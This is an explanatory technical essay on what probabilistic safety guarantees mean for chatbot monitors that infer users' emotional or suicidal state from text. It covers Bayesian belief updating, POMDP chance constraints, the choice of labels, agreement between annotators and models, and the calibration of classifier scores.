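# Probabilistic safety guarantees when a monitor must infer the user's emotional state from text

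## What a monitor guarantees when the user's state is hidden

Companies that run chatbots have begun to add monitors, which are software that reads a conversation, estimates how the user feels, and intervenes when the estimate looks bad. The intervention might be a helpline banner, a more careful reply, or a message to a relative. A designer who wants others to rely on a monitor may promise that the chance of a harmful outcome is at most some number, such as 5%, which is called the stated level of the guarantee. This promise is unusual because it depends on the user's emotional state, which neither the designer nor the monitor ever observes, and because the designer had to learn from data how that state shows up in text.

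Suppose a user types "I'm just tired of everything." The user may have had a long week, be depressed, or be thinking about suicide. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, writes that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are "often genuinely ambiguous". The monitor can stay silent, prompt the chatbot to ask a question, show a helpline number, or alert another person. Each action suits some of the people who would type that sentence and fails others. Showing a helpline number needlessly irritates the user for a moment, and calling a parent needlessly does more harm, but staying silent when the user is suicidal can result in a death.

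### From feeling to outcome

The hidden state is the user's emotional or mental condition, and several steps separate it from any harm. The user writes something, a classifier scores the text, and the monitor uses the score to form a belief about the state. A rule then determines, based on that belief, whether the monitor intervenes, and an intervention may or may not change what happens next. Each step adds uncertainty, though not always of the same kind.

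What people write does not always show what they feel. Anthropic points out that a user in distress may not mention thoughts of self-harm at first, so the need for caution may become clear only late in a long conversation. Conversely, a contented novelist may write a page of despair. A better classifier cannot remove this uncertainty, because two people in different emotional states can type the same words.

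The classifier also adds errors. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a monitor built by giving an ordinary language model written instructions. SHIELD reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then returns either "no intervention" or the text of a warning. It looks for five patterns, including emotional over-attachment and encouragement of social isolation. To test it, the researchers put 100 machine-written prompts to five chatbots, and one of the researchers, who had worked as a psychotherapist, marked the 498 resulting single-round conversations as appropriate or inappropriate. SHIELD missed 26 of the 64 inappropriate conversations and interrupted 22 of the 433 appropriate ones for which it returned a result.

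Those figures are for one set of instructions. When the team cut the instructions to just the names of the five risk categories, the share of inappropriate conversations that SHIELD caught fell from 59% to 30%. When they replaced the underlying model with Llama Guard 4, a model made for safety classification, it caught none. The conversations and labels were the same each time, so a classifier's output is evidence about the classifier as well as the user. SHIELD's output is only indirect evidence about the user, because the psychotherapist judged whether the exchange was appropriate, not how the user felt.

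Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, distinguish systems in which an estimate of the user's emotional state informs a human decision from those in which it directly triggers an automated response. They see material risks from systematic misclassification in both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that combines the two. An adult user nominates a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send a brief notice. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Human review can filter out some of the classifier's false alarms, but the reviewers also rely on what the user wrote, and they never see users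 the classifier did not flag.

The last step, from intervention to outcome, receives the least attention in discussions of accuracy. A Trusted Contact notice can reach someone only if the user set up the feature beforehand and the contact accepted the invitation. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be hard for someone in crisis. A monitor could therefore estimate the hidden state perfectly without reducing the rate of harm.

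### Belief and Bayes' rule

The monitor's belief is its current probability distribution over the hidden states. With only two states, crisis and no crisis, the belief reduces to a single number, the probability of crisis. To revise it after a message the monitor needs an observation model, which is the assumed probability of each kind of text, or of each classifier output, given each hidden state. Bayes' rule does the revising, and it takes its simplest form in odds:

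P(crisis | text) / P(no crisis | text) = [P(text | crisis) / P(text | no crisis)] × [P(crisis) / P(no crisis)]

The last factor is the odds of crisis before the message arrived. The factor in square brackets, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often people in crisis write such a text than other people do. Suppose the monitor starts with a 2% belief in crisis, or odds of 2 to 98, and uses a likelihood ratio of ten for sentences like "I'm just tired of everything". The new odds are 20 to 98, a belief of about 17%. The belief should have been 9% if the true ratio is five, and 29% if it is twenty. These differences come entirely from the observation model, which was estimated from data and may be inaccurate, since the text is the same in all three cases.

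The SHIELD results allow the same calculation with real counts, with an inappropriate exchange as the hidden state. Before SHIELD runs, the odds that a test conversation is inappropriate are 64 to 433. SHIELD intervenes in 59.4% of inappropriate conversations and 5.1% of appropriate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 11.7. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 38 to 22, so 63% of interventions are correct, as Ben-Zion and colleagues report. When SHIELD does not intervene, the probability that the conversation is inappropriate falls from 13% to 6%. But the 63% depends on a test set in which about one conversation in eight was inappropriate. If the rate were one in a hundred and the likelihood ratio stayed the same, only about 11% of interventions would be correct, and real crises are rarer than the problems in most test sets.

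### Deciding under a hidden state

What the chatbot does now affects how the user feels later in the conversation. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another under each action, and observation probabilities give the chance of each signal in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions also include a reward, which the decision-maker tries to maximise. Because the decision-maker cannot observe the state directly, it acts on its belief about the state.

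*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) describes a robot driving along a path whose segments differ in how cluttered they are. The robot can't be certain how cluttered a segment is, so it assigns a probability to each difficulty level. One of the rules that permit high speed applies only if the probability that the segment is clear passes a threshold, which the designers require to be at least 0.9. A shield blocks actions that break the rules. In the test, it intervened 7 times in 3,500 steps.

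The chatbot version has the same parts. In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026), the hidden state is the stage of a user's relationship with a chatbot, from using it as a tool to letting it displace human relationships. The actions are response strategies, such as reinforcing companionship or redirecting the user towards other people, and the observations are cues in the user's messages. Nobody can directly inspect a user's attachment or despair, and even asking the user only yields more text. This matters a great deal for a guarantee, because an engineer who doubts the robot's belief can check it by walking down the corridor and counting the obstacles, but there is no such check on a belief about the user.

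In this framework, a safety requirement is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a specified bad event to at most δ. *Sample Truncation for Scenario Approach to Closed-loop Chance Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2018) uses the equivalent requirement that the system meet its limits with a preset probability of 1 − δ. Both forms require the event to be defined. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), a trajectory is safe only if every state along it is safe. Picano and Niyato likewise count the bad event as having occurred if the user reaches the harmful stage at any turn within a fixed horizon, even if the user later recovers.

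The guarantee also depends on when the constraint applies. The 2022 paper observes that a constraint imposed only at the start does not account for how beliefs will be distributed later. Suppose nine conversations in ten carry a 1% risk and the tenth carries 41%. The average risk is 5%, so a constraint of δ = 5% holds at the start. By the middle of the tenth conversation, the monitor may have good evidence that the user is in serious danger, yet the original guarantee still formally holds. The paper's alternative enforces the constraint again from each later belief, which is probably closer to what a user or regulator would understand by "at most 5%".

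Exact probabilities are often too hard to calculate, so engineers estimate them by simulation. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to do this for trajectory planning. Engineers run many simulated trajectories and compute for each a number that is positive if the trajectory breaks the limit. They then sort these numbers and check that the appropriate upper quantile is not positive. With 1,000 runs and a tolerance of 5%, roughly 50 may fail. The method doesn't assume that disturbances follow a bell curve or any other standard shape, but it needs a simulator whose trajectories resemble the real ones. A spacecraft simulator is based on mechanics, whereas a simulator for a user in distress would have to be based on a model of how people respond to chatbots.

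### Three different probabilities

A guarantee usually involves several numbers between 0 and 1, and three of them are easy to confuse. One is the classifier's score, such as 0.8 for the message "I'm just tired of everything." Until someone has compared scores with known cases, a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80%, or any other particular share, of users whose messages get that score are in crisis.

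The designer computes the model probability of harm from a belief, a set of assumed transitions and a choice of intervention. For our user, it might be 3% over the rest of the conversation if the banner appears. The real frequency of harm is the share of actual users in that position who came to harm, which could be 1% or 9%. The 0.8 does not determine this frequency, and the 3% is accurate only if the assumptions behind the calculation are right.

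Designers usually prove guarantees about the probability of harm under their model, but nearly everyone else reads them as statements about how often harm really occurs. If the model and the world never differ by more than ε in the probability of any event, then a proved bound of δ under the model gives a bound of δ + ε on the real probability of harm. For example, if δ is 5% and ε is 10 percentage points, the real probability is at most 15%. The proof establishes δ but not ε, which depends on how well the designer learned the observation model and the transitions.

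Picano and Niyato's system admits a plan of replies only if the computed probability of staying out of the harmful stage is at least 1 − δ under every candidate user model in a set. They call the result a "model-based safety bound" and write that validation on data from long-running interactions is still needed to establish how well the model represents real users. Checking several candidates is better than trusting one because it protects against the errors the candidates cover, but a real user may behave like none of them.

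The real frequency of harm is hard to measure. Harm often happens after the user has closed the chat, so the company has no record of it. The count also comes from users who received interventions, so a low figure may mean that the monitor works well or that the users were never at much risk.

### What existing monitors promise

Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, has the simplest kind of monitor. A small model scans active conversations for moments when crisis resources could be useful, and a banner then points the user to helplines. Anthropic lists the triggers in its protocol on suicide and self-harm, and they include a user who wants to help someone else in distress and fiction with significant themes of suicide. A banner can therefore be correct even when the user is not in distress, so the rate of banners does not measure the rate of users in crisis.

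The current help page, Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, adds that a detection system separate from Claude produces the banner, and that the company would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone who could use it. It gives no rate for either error. The page now also offers a digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. After a banner appears, no other follows for about two hours, so during that time the monitor's belief does not affect whether the user sees a new one. A user who dismisses a banner over a short story and then starts to write about their own plans within those two hours would have to rely on Claude's replies.

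Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the Claude models of the time responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages with clear risk. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. These figures grade Claude's replies, so they are not a guarantee about the banner classifier. Anthropic does not state the classifier's miss rate, which is the share of users truly in the state for whom the monitor does not act. That rate matters because the evaluator Transluce reported in August 2026 that, resource banners aside, models are not generally safer in consumer chatbot apps than through the interface for developers. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google's Gemini chatbot will also direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis.

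OpenAI's safety summaries address a different weakness, the loss of context between chats. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A summary lets the next conversation start from something better than the base rate, but it doesn't provide a probability, and any mistake in it carries over. OpenAI's evaluations scored the summaries at 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

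OpenAI also reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, and by 50% in long single ones. The announcement gives no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different shares of users without a safe response. The same problem affects an earlier claim, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), of a 65–80% cut in replies that fell short of the company's standard. These figures also measure replies and are mostly useful for comparing versions. OpenAI gives no upper bound on harm for the summaries or Trusted Contact. SHIELD has no stated bound either. Its developers publish how often it misses cases and over-reacts, which neither company does for its own monitor, but the system gives no confidence ratings for its decisions.

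An outside test from October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a monitor that has no stated guarantee level. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, but their messages triggered no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes. A broken monitor could produce that pattern, but so could a working one that starts from a very low base rate and requires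 a great deal of evidence before it contacts a parent. Two alerts in 450 prompts is troubling either way, but OpenAI had never said how many warranted alerts its system might miss, so the testers had no promised rate to compare the results with.

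## Choosing the state to monitor and the labels that define it

If OpenAI had published a miss rate for its parent alerts, testers would have needed a list of teenagers who were truly in danger to check it, and someone would have had to decide who belonged on that list. Every guarantee about a hidden state depends on a decision like this. Designers learn the observation model from texts labeled, for example, "in crisis" or "not in crisis", and they count the monitor's misses against the same kind of label. If the labels come from strangers who read the messages, the guarantee is about how strangers interpret messages, even if the designer describes it as a guarantee about distress.

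A first-party label is the state the writer of a text reports, while a third-party label is the state another person or a model judges the writer to be in. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost note in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) that large collections of emotional speech usually have only third-party labels. The same is true of most text collections, because anyone can add a third-party label years later but a first-party label has to come from the writer.

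### Emotion, distress, intent and dependence

A designer has to choose what the labels describe before choosing who supplies them. Momentary emotion can change between two messages. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had people tag their feelings turn by turn during chats with language models, using the 20 terms of PANAS, a standard mood checklist. The team measured depression with a separate questionnaire that participants filled in before the chats. Momentary emotion and depression need different instruments because a person with depression can still laugh at a joke, so correctly detecting amusement in one message provides little evidence about lasting distress.

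Suicidal intent is narrower than distress, and it comes in degrees. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that compared people who had and had not expressed suicidal thoughts. The odds of later suicide were about 8.5 times as high for people with suicide plans as for those without, and about three times as high for people with a wish to die as for those without. Only four studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die, so the gap is uncertain, but a designer who puts both under one "suicidal" label is probably grouping people at quite different risk.

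Dependence doesn't show up in any single message. Ifländer and colleagues place over-dependence among the harms that build up over many turns, even if no individual reply is wrong. A dependent user may feel better after every chat, and a monitor of momentary emotion would then record each one as a success. To label dependence, someone would have to ask about weeks of use and about the user's other relationships.

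The list of categories matters even for momentary emotion. Ifländer and colleagues trace many failures of emotion recognition to the small sets of basic emotions that most datasets use. These sets can merge frustration with anger, and they omit whom the feeling is directed at. A user who is furious with a landlord and one who is furious with themselves would get the same label, though a crisis monitor should treat them differently.

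### Four sources for the label

The table uses suicidal intent as the state and shows, for each source of labels, the claim a designer could make at a stated level of 5%.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own report | The answer to a particular question at a particular time | Of users who would say yes if asked whether they are thinking of suicide, the monitor misses at most 5% |
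| Lay annotators | What ordinary readers infer from the text | Of users whose messages most annotators would read as suicidal, the monitor misses at most 5% |
| A clinician's assessment | A professional's judgement under a given procedure | Of users whom a clinician would assess as suicidal by this procedure, the monitor misses at most 5% |
| A later outcome | A recorded event within a set period | Of users who receive hospital treatment for self-harm within a year, the monitor misses at most 5% |

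These claims are about overlapping but different groups of people, and none of them implies another.

A user's own report is the most direct evidence of what they feel, but people withhold it. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (2018) reports that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not told anyone. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,074 people who had ever had such thoughts and found that about a quarter had never disclosed them. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than white participants to have disclosed them. Labels that depend on what people volunteer will therefore miss many cases, and more in some groups than in others. All these people did tell the researchers, though, so disclosure depends heavily on who asks and how.

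The label also depends on how the question is worded. *The prevalence of suicidal ideation identified by the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* (2011) compares how 331 women who had recently given birth answered two sets of questions about suicidal thoughts. Of the 209 who answered "never" on one, 23 gave enough positive answers on the other to count as cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Although both labels were first-party, a guarantee based on one would not apply to the other.

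Clinicians' judgement is far from a direct measurement, although clinicians can ask follow-up questions and many designers would regard their judgement as the best available standard. *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* (2008) compares treating clinicians' assessments with structured interviews that trained raters held with the same 218 patients. The interviews identified 59 patients with suicidal thoughts or acts, and the treating clinicians had recorded no suicidality in 30 of them. Kappa was 0.40. *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, a 2025 review of a proposed diagnosis for acute suicidal states, cites a study of 243 inpatients in which a checklist completed by clinicians correlated at only 0.37 with another inventory of the same syndrome. For depression, *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (2025) cites earlier work in which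 patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same individual symptom correlated moderately to strongly, but subscale scores did not match more closely than total scores, although researchers had expected them to.

These clinicians all worked with patients in treatment. A clinician who labels chat transcripts has only the text, which makes them more like a well-trained annotator. Clinicians can also agree on whether a chatbot's reply was appropriate but disagree about the user's state.

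Later outcomes are recorded independently of the text, which is a great advantage, but they can be far removed from the conversation. In the non-psychiatric settings that McHugh and colleagues studied, only 22% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, and only 0.3% of those who expressed such thoughts went on to die by suicide. On those figures, a monitor that recognised every expression of suicidal thoughts would still miss 78% of later suicides. This somewhat understates what a monitor could detect, because the studies usually relied on a single assessment and some followed people for many years, whereas a monitor can assess the user repeatedly. Still, the figures show that a guarantee about what users express would be a poor guarantee about deaths.

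Suicide remains hard to predict even with machine learning on richer data. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, largely from health records. The algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of cases, depending on the outcome and the study design. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to the general population, using a yearly suicide rate of one in 10,000. A flag with a likelihood ratio of ten, slightly better than the studies typically achieved, raises a person's probability of suicide that year from 0.01% to only 0.1%. Interventions can also distort outcome labels by preventing the events that the labels record.

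### How well readers recover what writers report

Most designers will use lay annotators or language models, because they can label thousands of messages cheaply. How much accuracy this loses depends on how often such readers agree with writers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six annotators then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

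The researchers treated the authors' labels as correct. Kappa between the authors and the majority vote of the readers ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The researchers also computed precision, the share of a reader's labels that the author had chosen, and recall, the share of the author's labels that the reader found. F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is perfect. The scores below are averages that weight each emotion equally. The last column gives F1 after the researchers merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups.

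| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 labels | F1, 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Annotators demographically like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models led because their recall was higher. They ticked more boxes and so found more of the authors' emotions, but each tick was no more likely to be right. People who shared the author's background did slightly better, but telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The seven-group scores are the most worrying for a monitor, because they show that readers often picked a different kind of emotion altogether, rather than merely confusing neighbours such as joy and excitement.

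The failures had three recognisable causes. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though the words give little evidence of them. Many of the misread posts were Reddit replies that annotators saw without the rest of the discussion. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. A monitor has more context than those annotators did, but its users will still often feel emotions their words barely show, or call themselves neutral while using emotional language.

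The study has limits as evidence about crisis chats. Public posts are mostly cheerful, and more than half of those in the study included images. The people who wrote the posts labelled what each one expressed, up to a year after writing it, which isn't quite the same as what they felt at the time. All five models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models do better on some material. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, each labeled by its writer, and had five observers read each of 500 of them. For negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 and 0.61 on an F1 that pools all labels, against 0.54 for the human observers. For positive emotions, the models were about level with people on that measure and worse on F1 averaged story by story. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a human annotator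 reads distress better than a model. But these accounts were unusually easy to read, because a chatbot had asked each writer guided questions about an event they had chosen for its emotional significance. Few people who open a chat window describe their feelings so fully.

Having a model reason about the user before labelling can make its labels less accurate. In the same study, when the models first wrote their own account of how the person had evaluated the event, F1 per story on negative emotions fell by 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT. Sun and colleagues observed that the models tended to describe the situation in exaggerated emotional terms, which may have led to errors in the labels.

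The results from real chats are much worse. Lubrano and colleagues collected 200 conversations from 11 participants and asked 11 models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to predict the participants' tags. F1 for exact matches ranged from 0.11 to 0.14. The scores are low partly because the test was harsh, since tagging was optional and a participant might feel nervous without saying so. Even with partial credit for near misses, the best model reached only 0.28. The average partial-credit score was 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and all 11 models scored lower for the group with a diagnosis. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the size of the gap could depend on who happened to take part. If the gap is real, a monitor's average accuracy will overstate its accuracy for the users who most need monitoring.

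In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants, mostly students, wrote to what they had been led to think was a customer-service chatbot, though a human operator typed the replies. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61, but with the participants at only about 0.21. Fear and relief, when marked at all, were usually marked only by the participant. The participants were acting out invented complaints, which may have weakened the link between feeling and text. Still, a crisis monitor would need to detect fear that only the writer notices.

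### Agreement between readers

Having several models read each message and trusting the labels they agree on can improve accuracy if the models' errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is correct about 93% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

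Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. They learned from similar text and probably absorbed the same conventions about which words go with which feelings. In the social media study, the five models were unanimous on 84% of decisions, against 70% for the human annotators, yet they matched the authors' own labels poorly. Many of those unanimous decisions were easy, since most of the 28 labels do not apply to any given post. Voting did not correct the models' mistakes on the "neutral" label. Authors chose it for 6.3% of posts, while the models' majority vote chose it for 0.1%, or about one post in the whole collection. The vote therefore missed nearly every post that its author considered neutral, even though the models agreed with one another less on this label than on most others.

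*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) reports a similar result with human readers as the standard. The majority vote of three models matched the majority vote of three people on 58.1% of passages, and on 65.8% of those where all three models agreed. Keeping only the unanimous labels would therefore have improved agreement with people, but about a third of those labels would still have differed from the human majority.

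Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. In the customer-service study, they reached a near-perfect kappa of 0.96 on gratitude, presumably because "thank you" is easy to spot. Yet of the messages that either an annotator or the participant marked as grateful, only 28% were marked by both. Customers often say thank you out of politeness, and the annotators all took it for gratitude. A designer can preserve disagreement between annotators by letting the classifier return a set of possible labels, but that doesn't help with a message that every annotator gets wrong.

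Getting consistent scores is difficult even with a single model. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models that accept audio score the same call-centre conversations repeatedly. Only 31 of 213 measures of the user's state met the team's criteria for reliability. A score that changes when the user has not changed is no basis for an intervention, and even a stable score may repeat the same error.

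### The case for third-party labels

Designers who rely on readers' labels can reasonably reply that most of the poor results concern fine distinctions between emotions, and a crisis monitor does not need to tell relief from gratitude. Li and colleagues found that readers did best, with nearly perfect labels, on posts with explicit wording such as "happy" or "thank you". The message "I want to kill myself" is closer to those posts than to the one from the ringneck dove's owner.

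El-Tawil and colleagues offer the strongest evidence on this side. They trained models on observers' emotion labels for recorded speech, then tested them, and language models without that training, against speakers' ratings of their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions for unscripted monologues scored near 0 for how calm or excited the speakers felt and about 0.3 for how negative or positive they felt. In passages of high personal significance, the score for negative or positive feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. People in crisis are usually talking about something that matters to them, so these passages may be the relevant ones. However, a language model decided which passages were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand for obvious errors.

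Self-reports are also less authoritative than they look. Li and colleagues reviewed the labels writers gave their own posts and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the text. They kept these labels because nobody could show that the writers had not felt that way. El-Tawil and colleagues used two datasets of recordings. In one, speakers rated how negative or positive they felt right after speaking, and their ratings agreed with observers' at about 0.30. In the other, which used acted conversations, speakers rated themselves after watching the recording, and agreement was 0.78. The researchers think the timing explains much of the difference. People who watch a recording of themselves are partly observers, so their self-ratings can drift towards what outsiders see.

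People may also write more candidly to a machine. *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* (2023) describes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell a clinician, and the computer interview predicted suicidality better. But the interview included direct questions about suicide, while most monitors only read what the user happens to write.

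The most persuasive argument for third-party labels is that a monitor may not need to know the user's state at all. Claude's crisis banner, for example, is meant to appear for a user who is worried about a friend, whatever the user feels. If the aim is to offer help whenever a sensible reader would, then the monitor should predict that reader's judgement, and third-party labels are the right ones to use. This seems correct for a minor intervention such as a banner. The designer must then state the guarantee as a claim about conversations in which readers would see a need for help. That guarantee does not cover users in crisis who write nothing that a reader would act on.

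### What a 95% catch rate can hide

The difference between the two claims can be large. Suppose 1,000 users are in the state, and reviewers who read their messages recognise it in 800 of them. The monitor acts for 760 of those 800 and for none of the other 200. The designer divides 760 by 800 and reports a sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, of 95%. The true sensitivity is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%, so the true miss rate is 24% rather than 5%.

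A larger test would not reveal the problem. With a million users, the designer would get the same 95% with a narrower margin of error. More cautious reviewers might not reveal it either. If they also mark 100 users who are in fact fine, and the monitor acts for 95 of those, the measured figure is 855 out of 900, which is still 95%.

In general, if reviewers recognise a share r of the users in the state, and the monitor acts for a share s of those and a share u of the rest, then

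true sensitivity = r × s + (1 − r) × u

With r at 80% and s at 95%, the true sensitivity lies between 76% and 96%, depending on u. Setting u to zero is pessimistic, because a monitor may pick up signs that reviewers overlook. But the designer cannot estimate u from the reviewers' labels, which count those 200 users as not being in the state. Any alert for them looks like a false alarm, so training on these labels tends to lower u.

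An 80% recognition rate may also be too high. In the study of adolescent outpatients, the treating clinicians had recorded suicidality in 29 (49%) of the 59 patients in whom the structured interviews found it. If labels of that quality defined the state and u were zero, a measured sensitivity of 95% would correspond to a true sensitivity of about 47%, assuming the interviews were correct. To estimate r for a chatbot, a designer would have to ask users whether they were in the state, including a sample of users whose messages no reviewer had flagged.

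## Calibrating the classifier's scores

Once a designer has settled on labels, they can compare the classifier's scores with them. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies: of the messages that score 0.2, 20% carry the label "crisis". As a formula, for every score q,

P(label is "crisis" | score = q) = q

Calibration is defined relative to the label, not the user's actual emotional state. It matters because the monitor treats the score as a probability when it forms its belief. If only 40% of messages that score 0.8 are crises, the error carries into every later calculation, including the one that produces the guarantee's stated probability.

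### Measuring the error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The designer sorts test cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both measures. The table shows both calculations for 1,000 invented messages.

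| Score | Messages | Labelled "crisis" | Observed frequency | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 0 | 17.64 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0 | 12.60 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.016 | 16.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% | 0.016 | 46.24 |

The 0.80 row has a gap of 0.40 and holds 4% of the messages, so its weighted gap is 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016. For the Brier score, each of the row's 16 crisis messages contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and each of the other 24 contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The contributions from all 1,000 messages add up to 46.24, so the Brier score is 46.24 / 1,000, or about 0.046.

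A monitor that contacts a relative at a score of 0.8 acts only on the 40 messages in the 0.80 row, where the score is twice the observed frequency. The ECE is still only 0.016, meaning that scores are off by less than two percentage points on average, because the average is dominated by 900 low-scoring messages on which no monitor would act.

A low ECE doesn't show that the scores are informative either. A classifier that gave every message the base rate, 0.052, as its score would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.052 × 0.948 = 0.049, a little worse than the 0.046 in the table, because the Brier score also penalises a failure to distinguish crises from other messages. The difference is small because crises are rare. A constant forecast of the base rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is close to zero whenever p is.

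Brier scores for rare events are easy to misread because a constant forecast equal to the event rate already scores close to zero. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, a study of Swedish psychiatric patients, reports Brier scores of 0.028 for events within 90 days of a visit and 0.015 for events within 30 days, and cites their closeness to zero as a sign of good calibration. If 1.5% of visits preceded an event, a forecast of 1.5% for every visit would also score 0.015. The study's calibration plots, which show close agreement between predicted and observed risk, are much better evidence of calibration. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, the best model's Brier score was 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 a constant forecast would have scored.

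### Errors that an average hides

Designers can look for the problem in the 0.80 row by reporting more than the average gap. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* reports the average gap between predicted and observed risk, the gap that 90% of predictions stay within, and the largest gap. For a monitor, the most useful figure would be the gap near the score at which it intervenes.

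Calibration errors often occur among high scores. *Predicting suicidality in people living with HIV in Uganda* tested a model that used clinical and psychosocial data rather than text. Even after recalibration, only scores below 0.4 matched the observed rates. Scores between 0.4 and 0.7 were too high, and those above 0.7 were erratic. High scores are rare, so there are few cases for measuring their errors or correcting them.

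Small samples also make ECE uncertain. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The best had an ECE of 0.068, with a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.142. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1. The slopes in this study ranged from 0.65, which means the predictions were too extreme, to 2.69, which means they were not extreme enough.

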